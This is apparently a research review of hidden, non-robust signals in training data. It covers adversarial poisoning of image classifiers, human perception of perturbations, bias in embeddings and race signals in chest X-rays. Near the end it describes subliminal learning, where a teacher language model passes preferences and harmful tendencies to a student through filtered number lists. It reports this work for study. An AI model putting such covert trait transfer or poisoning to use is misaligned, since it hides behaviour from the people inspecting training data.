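The best evidence that non-robust features can carry human class relations comes from patterns that imitate another class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) perturbed every training image of a class towards one other class and kept the correct labels. A network trained on dog images with a hidden cat signal later classified ordinary cat images as dogs. Nakkiran had predicted this label swap from the relabelling results. The network also did as badly on the unperturbed originals of its training images as on new images, so it had relied more on the hidden signal than on the visible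 dogs.

The effect lasted because real cat images also contain the signal. A hidden pattern in the training images can therefore create a chosen link between two classes that also appears on unaltered images. But this only swaps the classes' names, which doesn't make the classes similar.

Adding the signal to fewer pictures might produce something closer to a relation. Suppose a collection has equally many whale and cow pictures, and a cow signal is added to 10% of the whale pictures. If the signal is as strong there as in real cows, 10 of every 110 pictures that contain it are labeled "whale". A network given only the signal would assign a probability of 91% to "cow" and 9% to "whale", much as it would after training on a soft label. The network can learn from this perturbation because it is fixed in advance. In adversarial training, the perturbation changes with the network and trains it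 to ignore such signals.

However, the network also sees the whale or the cow. It can learn that the cow signal means "whale" when it appears with a whale's outline and "cow" when it appears with a cow's. The 9% would then matter only when the outline is unclear. Blur and noise make outlines unclear, but in most of the medical collections that Mouton and colleagues studied, they also ruined hidden signals. The relation might therefore fail in the conditions where it would be useful.

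Hidden signals can also improve recognition when they appear only in training. Sang and colleagues cut the training images for four CIFAR-10 classes to a tenth. They then perturbed images from the other six classes towards the four, labelled them accordingly, and added enough of them to double each reduced class. The test images were unaltered:

| Class | Reduced training set | With perturbed images added |
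|---|---|---|
| Frog | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| Horse | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Ship | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Truck | 54.1% | 61.7% |
| Average | 49.5% | 54.7% |

The gain is consistent with a lasting benefit from the signals, but it could also come from the added labels alone. Doubling the number of images labelled "frog" makes a network predict "frog" more often, which raises accuracy on frogs whatever the added images contain. The published table covers only the four reduced classes, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell on the other six. A control group of unperturbed images with the same labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

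Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked inside the networks more directly. They trained ResNet-18s on altered CIFAR-10 images, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 unaltered images. If the frozen layers had learned nothing useful about ordinary images, the result should be no better than with a network of random weights. The table gives the best accuracy reached at any point in training:

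| Images used to train the frozen layers | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 36.0% |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | 70.0% |
| Random pattern for each class | 66.8% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 58.7% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 39.6% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 34.1% |

Several of these networks had learned representations that were useful for ordinary images, even though their own last layers used them poorly. But what made the representations useful didn't always come from the pattern. With random and autoregressive patterns, the networks learned about the images' content in the first epochs, when accuracy peaked. Further training on the pattern made the representations worse.

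Only the perturbations towards a wrong class clearly fit the idea. With these, the representations kept improving as training went on. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the perturbations consisting of features that networks use for real images. The shared error-minimising patterns left representations slightly worse than random ones. Arbitrary patterns that are easy to learn thus seem unsuitable for this purpose, though they would also give someone the most freedom to write in a relation.

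This is not evidence of class relations, but comparing the distances between classes in the same frozen networks' representations of unaltered images could provide some. For a pattern that linked whales to cows, the two classes would have to lie closer together than in a network trained without the pattern.

To stop networks from learning a fixed pattern, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the altered images and removed from each image the directions the classifier used. Networks trained on the resulting images could learn their content again. This works for patterns that all images of a class share, so anyone who suspected a hidden relation of this form could remove it without knowing what it was.

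### Signals aimed at a text

If lasting signals have to resemble something in ordinary images, the designer needs a source of signals that also express meaning. CLIP is an obvious candidate because it can compare images with text. One could perturb pictures of whales and cows until CLIP's representations of them moved closer to its representation of the words "a land mammal". The relation would then come partly from language.

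A small change to an image can easily move its representation. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method that takes each image in a small batch, lowers the cosine similarity between the altered image's representation and the original's, and raises its similarity to the representation of the least similar image in the batch. The method confines most of the change to fine detail, where people notice it least. On CIFAR-10, it changed the network's answer for 99.94% of images with an average total change of 0.26, or about one brightness step per pixel value.

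"Semantic similarity" here means nearness in a network's representation. Luo and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the classifier gave a wrong answer, which doesn't require the altered image to share any meaning with its target. Their preference for fine detail also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings, because pretrained early layers are likely to filter out the changes that are hardest to see.

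Since CLIP also matched faint patterns to random letters, a whale picture altered to move closer to "a land mammal" may contain nothing related to mammals. No published study seems to have trained a second network on images altered in this way. Such a network could learn the relation between whales and cows only if it responded to the same pattern as CLIP, and if whale and cow pictures shared that pattern for reasons that also hold in unaltered photographs. If whales and cows share no such pattern naturally, a perturbation can add one to the training images, but new photographs of whales still won't contain it.

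## Experiments on what people can see in hidden signals

Everything so far assumes that people see only noise in a hidden signal. If the signal contained something they could recognise at very low contrast, such as a fin or a patch of fur, it might carry human class relations for that reason. Researchers have checked this by processing perturbations until a pattern appears and by asking people to judge perturbed images.

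The results are easy to mix up because the studies put different questions to people:

| Finding | Question | What it implies about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the change | Has someone altered this image? | It isn't hidden, whatever it contains |
| Their choices shift towards the target class | Which of two options fits better? | Human vision responds to it, perhaps very weakly |
| They recognise the target class | What does this show? | It contains familiar content, and is no longer hidden if they see that content in the image itself |

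A signal meant to be both imperceptible and meaningful has to go unnoticed and either still shift people's choices or become recognisable once someone processes it. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests only whether people notice changes. Each participant sees 50 pictures of birds, some unaltered and some with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and decides which ones have been altered. A correct answer doesn't show whether the participant saw anything meaningful in the change.

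### Perturbations averaged over 270 networks

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, using 270 networks. For each photograph, they gave every network ten copies with slightly different random noise and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. A perturbation from a single network looked like static, but the average for a picture of a shark showed the outline of a shark.

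Averaging the perturbations preserves the pattern they share and shrinks their independent noise, as in the toy case of 1,000 faint pixels. If the pattern is ten times weaker than the noise in each perturbation, it becomes 1.6 times stronger than the noise after averaging if the noise is independent only across the 270 networks, and about 5 times stronger if it is also independent across the ten copies. Averaging also combines parts of the pattern, since one network's perturbation may alter the shark's fin and another's the tail.

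Averaging also removes anything that differs between networks, including quirks of the kind Nakkiran exploited. The average therefore shows what the networks' perturbations have in common, which may be a small part of what any one perturbation contains.

Menn and colleagues found two kinds of recognisable pattern in the perturbations. In masking, the perturbation is a faint negative of the photograph's own features and lowers their contrast. In generation, it adds features of another class. Masking occurs mostly when the attack has no chosen target, and generation mostly when it has one.

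To measure how recognisable masking was, the researchers raised the contrast of the averaged perturbations and divided them into four sets of 50. Twelve people labelled each set, choosing from the 20 class names. After the highest and lowest scores in each set were dropped, average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. A VGG-16 network not used to make the perturbations correctly identified 56.0% of the averaged ones and 5.5% of those from a single network.

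However, the correct answer in this test was the class of the original photograph. People recognised a shark in the perturbation of a shark picture. This shows that the attack weakened visible features of the shark, but not that a perturbation towards "whale" contains anything whale-like.

Generation is the kind that matters for class relations, but the evidence for it is a set of examples that were not tested on people. A Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. When the two classes were very different, such as a car and a snake, the features tended to cancel out when the perturbations were averaged. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that there are many ways to turn a car into a plane, so each network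 adds something different. Recognisable features emerged most clearly between classes that already look alike. Whales and cows don't look alike, so a perturbation from one to the other would probably average out to very little.

### Whether the recognisable part does the work

Menn and colleagues also measured how well the perturbations misled networks that had not been used to make them. They changed every pixel value by 0.02, or about five brightness steps, so that all the full perturbations had the same size:

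| Added to the photographs | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random changes | 81.8% |
| Perturbation from one network | 63.3% |
| Averaged perturbation | 13.2% |
| Averaged perturbation, inside the object's outline only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, background only | 60.6–69.0% |

The ranges cover three attack methods, but the third and fourth rows cover only one. Menn and colleagues conclude that recognisable features play a large role in misleading networks, because the part inside the outline did more damage than the background even though it covered less of the image.

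This comparison shows where a perturbation works but not what it contains, because the area inside the outline includes faint textures as well as the recognisable shape. Networks classify a picture largely by its object, so changes to the object should affect the classification more than changes to the background, whatever form they take.

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) has the same problem. The researchers limited their perturbations by a measure of perceived image quality instead of a pixel budget, and the changes then fell more often on regions that matter for a network's decision. They call such perturbations "semantically explainable", but the term refers only to where the changes fall. They identified the important regions from the network's own activations and asked no people.

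Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain why the relabelling experiments worked. Masking can't explain their success, because weakening the bird in a picture labelled "cat" doesn't show a network what cats look like. Generation could, but many of the relabelled images paired classes that look quite different, and the averaged features tended to cancel out for such pairs.

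### Choices after a brief glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people perturbed photographs rather than averaged perturbations with the contrast raised. They computed the perturbations on ten networks together, after adding to each a layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

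The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, a change large enough for people to see. Any disturbance that large might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues included a control that used the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation disturbs the image as much but no longer lines up with it.

Many participants did more than one of the three tasks, so there are 91 sets of results. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the control. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Their experiment has the same number of participants as the earlier one, in total and in each task, so it is probably the same data rather than a replication.

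Another condition in the 2018 experiment gives better evidence that people respond to the target class. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers were wrong, and damage to the image alone would not favour either. People still picked the target more than half the time in all three tasks, though the preference was significant only when they answered quickly.

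Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that would leave the class clear to people who had time to look, and they did not claim to fool such viewers. The experiment shows that a visible change can bias people, so it is not yet evidence about hidden signals.

### Smaller changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness steps and removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. In the most informative of these experiments, with 389 participants, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked to pick the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer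 or less distorted version.

People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points over all perturbation sizes. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose it 52% of the time, and a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If choices are random whenever the perturbation has no effect, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

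This is the best evidence that a signal close to the limit of visibility has some meaning for people, but it does not show recognition. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single images and asked what they were, people made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. People may also have noticed the signal. In a separate check for a similar experiment, they saw the perturbed images as more distorted than the controls, although this did not explain their choices.

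The bias also seems to depend partly on ordinary visual structure, such as a faint edge that makes an omelette look a little more like a cat. People preferred perturbations from self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, to those from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences rose slightly with the difference in edges (rank correlation 0.16).

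### Guessing what the machine saw

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported much stronger agreement between people and networks. Most participants had to guess which label a network had given to a strange image. The images included abstract patterns, coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch, and objects with an altered surface. In all eight experiments, more than 80% of participants did better than chance.

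Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance says little about how often they agree with the network. They calculated the average agreement from the same data:

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
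| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

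With 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches in 48 trials to count as agreeing with the network, and about 45% of blindfolded participants would also meet that threshold. The criticism is fair, though agreement of 10% is still almost five times the rate expected from guessing.

The remaining agreement apparently came from people using colour and shape to rule out labels. Dujmović and colleagues tested ten images that a network had labelled confidently, asking people to choose between the network's label and three alternatives. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives fit the image about as well as that label, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a fluorescent orange curve labelled "volcano", the closer alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Volcanoes and table lamps both glow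 orange in pictures but have little in common in meaning, so this kind of agreement doesn't show that an image conveys the meaning of its label.

Agreement also varied with the images. A few of the original 48 patterns plainly showed their target, such as a chain-link fence, while 21 produced no more agreement than guessing would. Dujmović and colleagues then made new images of static, and agreement was at chance for all of them.

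Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the target in images with thousands of minuscule changes. They suggested that the reason might be the limits of human eyesight, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make strange mistakes on features that people can see clearly, such as an unusual colour or pose. That is a good reply about visible patterns, but limited eyesight remains a plausible obstacle for changes of one or two brightness steps. It can't be the only obstacle, because a perturbation from a single network still looked like noise after Menn and colleagues raised its contrast.

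*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. The orange curve suggests that they often wouldn't, because people can see it but it doesn't make them think of volcanoes in particular.

### Robust networks and larger changes

People change their answers when the perturbations come from robust networks and are large enough. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained on adversarial perturbations of total size up to 3. When perturbations made with these networks reached a total size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations from standard networks had very little effect. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a perturbation of total size 30 changes each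 color value by about 20 brightness steps.

This fits the distinction between robust and non-robust features. The perturbations that changed what people saw were far larger than those in the relabelling experiments, and they came from networks trained to rely less on hidden signals. Such perturbations could make a whale look more like a cow, but the relation would then be visible.

Robust training doesn't guarantee that a model will categorize images as people do either, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The study collected ten judgements on each of 1,008 images from a pool of 64 people, with two possible categories per image.

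### The missing test of class relations

None of these studies tested whether a perturbation towards one class makes people think of a related class. Zhou and Firestone came closest when they asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices. People chose the network's first choice less often than when the alternative was a random label (61.6% against 74.2%), so they found the second choice more plausible than a random label. But the pairs included "bagel" and "pretzel", which look alike.

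The omelette experiment has a related limitation. Each of its four target pairs combined an animal and an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. The results therefore don't show whether people saw something specifically cat-like in the "cat" version or only something animal-like, which would still be a class relation, but a broad one.

Researchers could change the question slightly by perturbing one copy of an omelette picture towards "whale" and another towards "shark", then asking people which looks more like a cow. Cows don't look much like either animal, so if people tended to choose the whale version, that would suggest the signal contains something they associate with mammals.

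Other recent studies suggest better ways to record the answers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) let people choose any of the ten digits for ambiguous images and recorded the distribution of their answers, which shows which classes people confuse. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) added a "Cannot tell" button, because people who must choose a class will sometimes guess correctly.

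The main obstacle is that the effect is small. Changes of 2 brightness steps moved people's choices towards the target itself by only 2 percentage points. If the effect on a related class were half as large, an experiment would need about 20,000 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

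## Hidden signals that carry spurious or biased associations

If faint patterns barely affect people's choices, people are also unlikely to notice when such a pattern links the wrong classes. Abreu and colleagues asked whether teaching models semantic knowledge about how classes are related could counter known biases in data, by giving the models fairer associations that are closer to current social expectations. They also warned researchers to avoid embedding biased associations.

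Bias could enter in two ways. Someone might choose biased class relations and write them into the images, in which case the signal works as intended. Or the chosen relations might be harmless, but the model also learns an association that nobody chose, such as a link between a disease and one hospital's scanner. Anyone who reads the list of chosen relations can spot only the first problem.

### Bias in class trees and word embeddings

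ImageNet took its categories, including those for people, from WordNet. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed 2,832 of the people categories and judged 1,593 offensive or sensitive. They found only 158 of the other 1,239 easy to picture. A category such as "philanthropist" has no particular look, so a model trained on pictures of philanthropists can learn little except what sort of person tends to get the label.

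Path similarity assigns a score to every pair of categories in the tree, including offensive ones. The usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet mostly avoids this problem because only three of its classes are people. CIFAR-100 has five: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. These classes are harmless, but scoring their similarity still requires choosing whether sex or age matters more. If a soft label splits a girl's picture between "girl" and "woman", the network learns that sex matters more, and if it splits the picture between "girl" and "boy", the network learns that age does. The CIFAR-100 groups avoid this choice by putting all five classes together, but a method that needs a distance for each pair has to make it.

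Relations learned from text have a different problem. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that appear near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured how pleasant a word w is in such an embedding:

s(w) = average cosine of w with pleasant words − average cosine of w with unpleasant words

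They compared the average s for two groups of words and divided the difference by the standard deviation of s over all the words. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects by 1.50 standard deviations, and names common among white Americans scored as more pleasant than names common among Black Americans by 1.41. The embedding learned both associations in the same way and almost equally strongly, so these scores can't be used to tell the harmless association from the prejudiced one. An occupation's closeness to female words also had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women working in it. That association is statistically accurate, but a classifier that used it would be more likely to mistake a woman doctor for a nurse.

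Such associations are hard to remove. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender and removed it from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this correction in *Lipstick on a Pig* by using a program to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding into two clusters. The clusters matched the original male and female bias for 99.9% of the words before the correction and for 92.5% after it. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "woman", but it is still close to the other occupations that people associate with women. Class relations consist of this kind of closeness, so a table of relations from a corrected embedding could still be biased.

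The geometry of hidden signals does not prevent bias either, because faint patterns can reproduce a biased table of similarities as easily as a fair one.

### Who would decide

Abreu and colleagues' appeal to social expectations leaves open whose expectations count. In their example of a household robot, WordNet's classification of something as simple as cough syrup can differ from the owner's. People disagree far more about how occupations, religions or ethnic groups relate to each other, and their views change. WordNet's editors chose one set of relations and the writers of web text unintentionally created another, but neither group was deciding how an image classifier should treat people.

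Soft labels are easier to challenge than hidden signals, which is a reason to prefer them even if both worked equally well. Someone can look up the row for "nurse" in a table of soft labels and object to it. To object to a hidden signal, that person would first have to know that it exists and then work out what it links. Publishing the table of intended relations would largely solve this problem, but only for the relations that someone chose.

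### Race in medical images

The best-known example of an association people cannot see comes from radiology. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. Radiologists generally believe that scans don't reveal race, which the researchers define as a social, political and legal construct rather than a biological one.

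The study measures success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. These are the results for Black patients:

| Training images | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC (Boston) | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
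| Chest X-rays, Emory | 0.99 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not tested |

Each chest X-ray collection contains between 223,000 and 229,000 images. The models also worked on images from other hospitals, so they can't have relied only on the habits of one radiology department.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested directly whether radiologists can see race in chest X-rays. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience judged 480 X-rays and identified race only marginally better than chance. A simple classifier fitted to the representations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, reached 0.78 for Black patients. The result shows that radiologists don't normally see race in X-rays, but these three had no practice at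 the task, so it doesn't rule out that they could learn to.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the signal by removing parts of the images. When they filtered out fine detail, performance held up until the images were badly degraded. When they filtered out coarse structure instead, performance stayed high even after the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. Performance on one ninth of an image was usually almost as good as on the whole, and it was still better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

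These tests show that information about race is present at every level of detail. However, the team trained the models on the filtered images, so the tests don't show which levels an ordinary model uses when it has all of them.

### Invisible or non-robust

A signal that people cannot see may still be robust. Showing that the race signal is non-robust would require an adversarial attack on the predictions, and Gichoya and colleagues report none. They added noise, which lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur, which lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. But we can learn little about the worst-case perturbation from random noise, as in the toy example of 1,000 faint pixels.

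Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated an even simpler signal than the 4-by-4 images: the number of pixels at each grey level, which contains no anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. The 4-by-4 images therefore may not show that the signal is coarse and robust.

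Coarse signals can still be fragile. Suppose X-rays of one group are on average one brightness step lighter than those of another, and each pixel varies randomly by 20 steps. Shrinking a 320-by-320 image to 4 by 4 averages 6,400 pixels into each new pixel, which cuts the random variation to 0.25 steps. The one-step difference is then easy to detect, but an attack that shifts every pixel by one step would make each group look like the other. If the difference were 20 steps, the same attack would hardly matter, and the signal would be robust even if radiologists never noticed it.

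The signal may well be a mixture of both kinds. Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features in chest X-rays, but they were predicting pneumonia and did not test race. The race studies are therefore good evidence that models can use associations experts cannot see, but only indirect evidence about non-robust features.

### Possible causes of the race signal

Gichoya and colleagues tested several simple explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body type together reached 0.65, far below the image models. But when they trained on data with equal disease distributions, the AUC on the Boston X-rays was only 0.75, which fits less well with their conclusion that disease plays little part. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set could also explain the drop.

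A heart ultrasound study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), suggests a larger role for such indirect cues. It varied the mix of patients in the training data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women, so a model could predict race fairly well just by recognising sex. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how strongly race correlated with age or sex, and the upper end matched the AUC for predicting age or sex itself. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of age and sex.

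Duffy and colleagues conclude that much of a model's success at predicting race could come from confounders, meaning other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups. Their models were much worse at predicting race than the X-ray models, so this explanation may not fully apply to X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026) similarly attributes most of the predictive performance on chest X-rays to non-biological confounders. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work that found technical settings, such as the patient's position, to be a major contributor.

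No single confounder has to be strong, because small differences in age, illness, equipment and positioning could add up, like the faint pixels in the toy case. However, Gichoya and colleagues' combined test suggests that the few confounders they measured aren't enough.

This matters for class relations because the networks don't need a biological link between race and the image to associate them. If images of two classes differ in many small ways for social or technical reasons, a network can learn an association from those differences combined, and it may be that no one can identify them.

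### Harm to diagnosis

A model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, even though the original network had been trained without race labels. But Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker and colleagues later found about as much racial information in diagnostic models as in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Learning to diagnose disease may therefore have added little of this information.

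Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a model actually uses such information. Two later studies tested this, with rather different results.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays with different methods and settings. Models whose representations contained more information about patients' race, sex or age also tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs. This would be expected if the models used that information, but a third factor, such as the training method, could affect both.

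Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the information instead. They took representations from six pretrained networks, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, and refitted the diagnostic classifier:

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
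|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Race was easy to predict but hardly contributed to diagnosis, whereas heart failure was harder to predict but contributed more. Diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069 across nine networks, far more than the effect of removing race. Kim and colleagues found that these differences instead followed how common each condition was in each group.

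The removal was incomplete, as it was for word embeddings. A non-linear classifier could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. A stricter, non-linear removal method gave the same ranking, with race still contributing much less than heart failure. The experiment also tested only simple classifiers fitted to frozen networks, so a network trained as a whole could use the signal more.

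Unequal diagnosis is well documented. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 X-rays and found that, for the three conditions they highlight, the model's missed diagnoses varied more between groups than the radiologists' did. On a larger collection, the model wrongly declared Black women healthy especially often. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that such errors are serious because a patient wrongly called healthy gets no treatment. But Sutariya and Petersen report that some published racial disparities tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. The evidence for unequal results is therefore stronger than the evidence that a hidden race signal causes them.

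### Subliminal learning in language models

An experiment with language models is a more extreme case, because people could inspect all the training data and still find no sign of what the models learned from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. The experiment is analogous to hidden signals in images but isn't evidence about them.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that contained more than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

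The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. When they came from different model families, the student didn't acquire the preference. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters θ₀, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change a, giving θ₀ + a. On any input, its output changes by about Ja, where J describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by

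b = η JᵀJa

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

a · b = η ‖Ja‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it covers only one small training step, and real training takes many.

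They also showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the teacher a few extra outputs that had nothing to do with the digits and trained it to recognise digits as usual. They then trained the student only to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised more than half of the real digits, but only if it started with the teacher's initial parameters.

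In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced subliminal learning in language models to the small share of the training text where teachers with different preferences would have written different words or numbers. Ignoring those places during training removed most of the effect. Small changes, such as rephrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

Subliminal signals depend on a shared starting point and so resemble the quirks of a single network, unlike the perturbations in the relabelling experiments, which worked across network designs. But many image classifiers also start from the same published weights. If one of them served as a teacher, supplying soft labels or perturbations to train another, the student might acquire associations that are not in the table of intended relations. No one seems to have tested this for class relations.

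### Checking for associations that inspection cannot reveal

Filtering the images is the simplest check. If an unwanted association disappears when part of the image is missing, that part probably carried it. Sutariya and Petersen tried this with chest X-rays by masking everything outside the lungs, cropping the image to the lungs, or evening out the local contrast. They trained diagnostic networks on the Boston images and then measured how well a new last layer could predict race:

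| Preparation | Race AUC, same source | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUC, Stanford | Average diagnostic gap between races, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to predict at the second hospital with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Race was still as easy to predict at the original hospital, so cropping may have made the race signal less transferable between hospitals without removing it. Masking reduced race prediction at Stanford the most but left the diagnostic gap unchanged, so a weaker signal doesn't guarantee fairer results. A filter also misses any association that is spread across the whole image, as the race signal appears to be.

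Comparing a standard model with a robust one follows the definition of non-robust features more directly. If both models have the same training data and only the standard one links two classes, a non-robust feature may be responsible. The comparison misses signals that are invisible but robust, such as a large difference in overall brightness, because both models can use them. It can also wrongly point to a non-robust feature, since adversarial training changes a model's accuracy and the kinds of mistakes it makes, and an association might disappear for those reasons instead.

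A third option is to calculate mistake severity separately for each group of people. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on each of two groups, and 20 are severe in the first group and 40 in the second. Severe mistakes make up 30% of the total, a figure that hides the difference between the groups. This check requires a record of who belongs to which group, and it finds only the differences that someone thought to look for. A gap can also have causes other than a hidden signal, such as a disease being more common in one group.

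The measure of severity can also be biased. WordNet places doctors and nurses close together, since both are health professionals. If a model regularly labels women doctors as nurses, path similarity will rate those mistakes as mild. If the model learned its class relations from the same tree used to score its mistakes, it may even appear to have improved.

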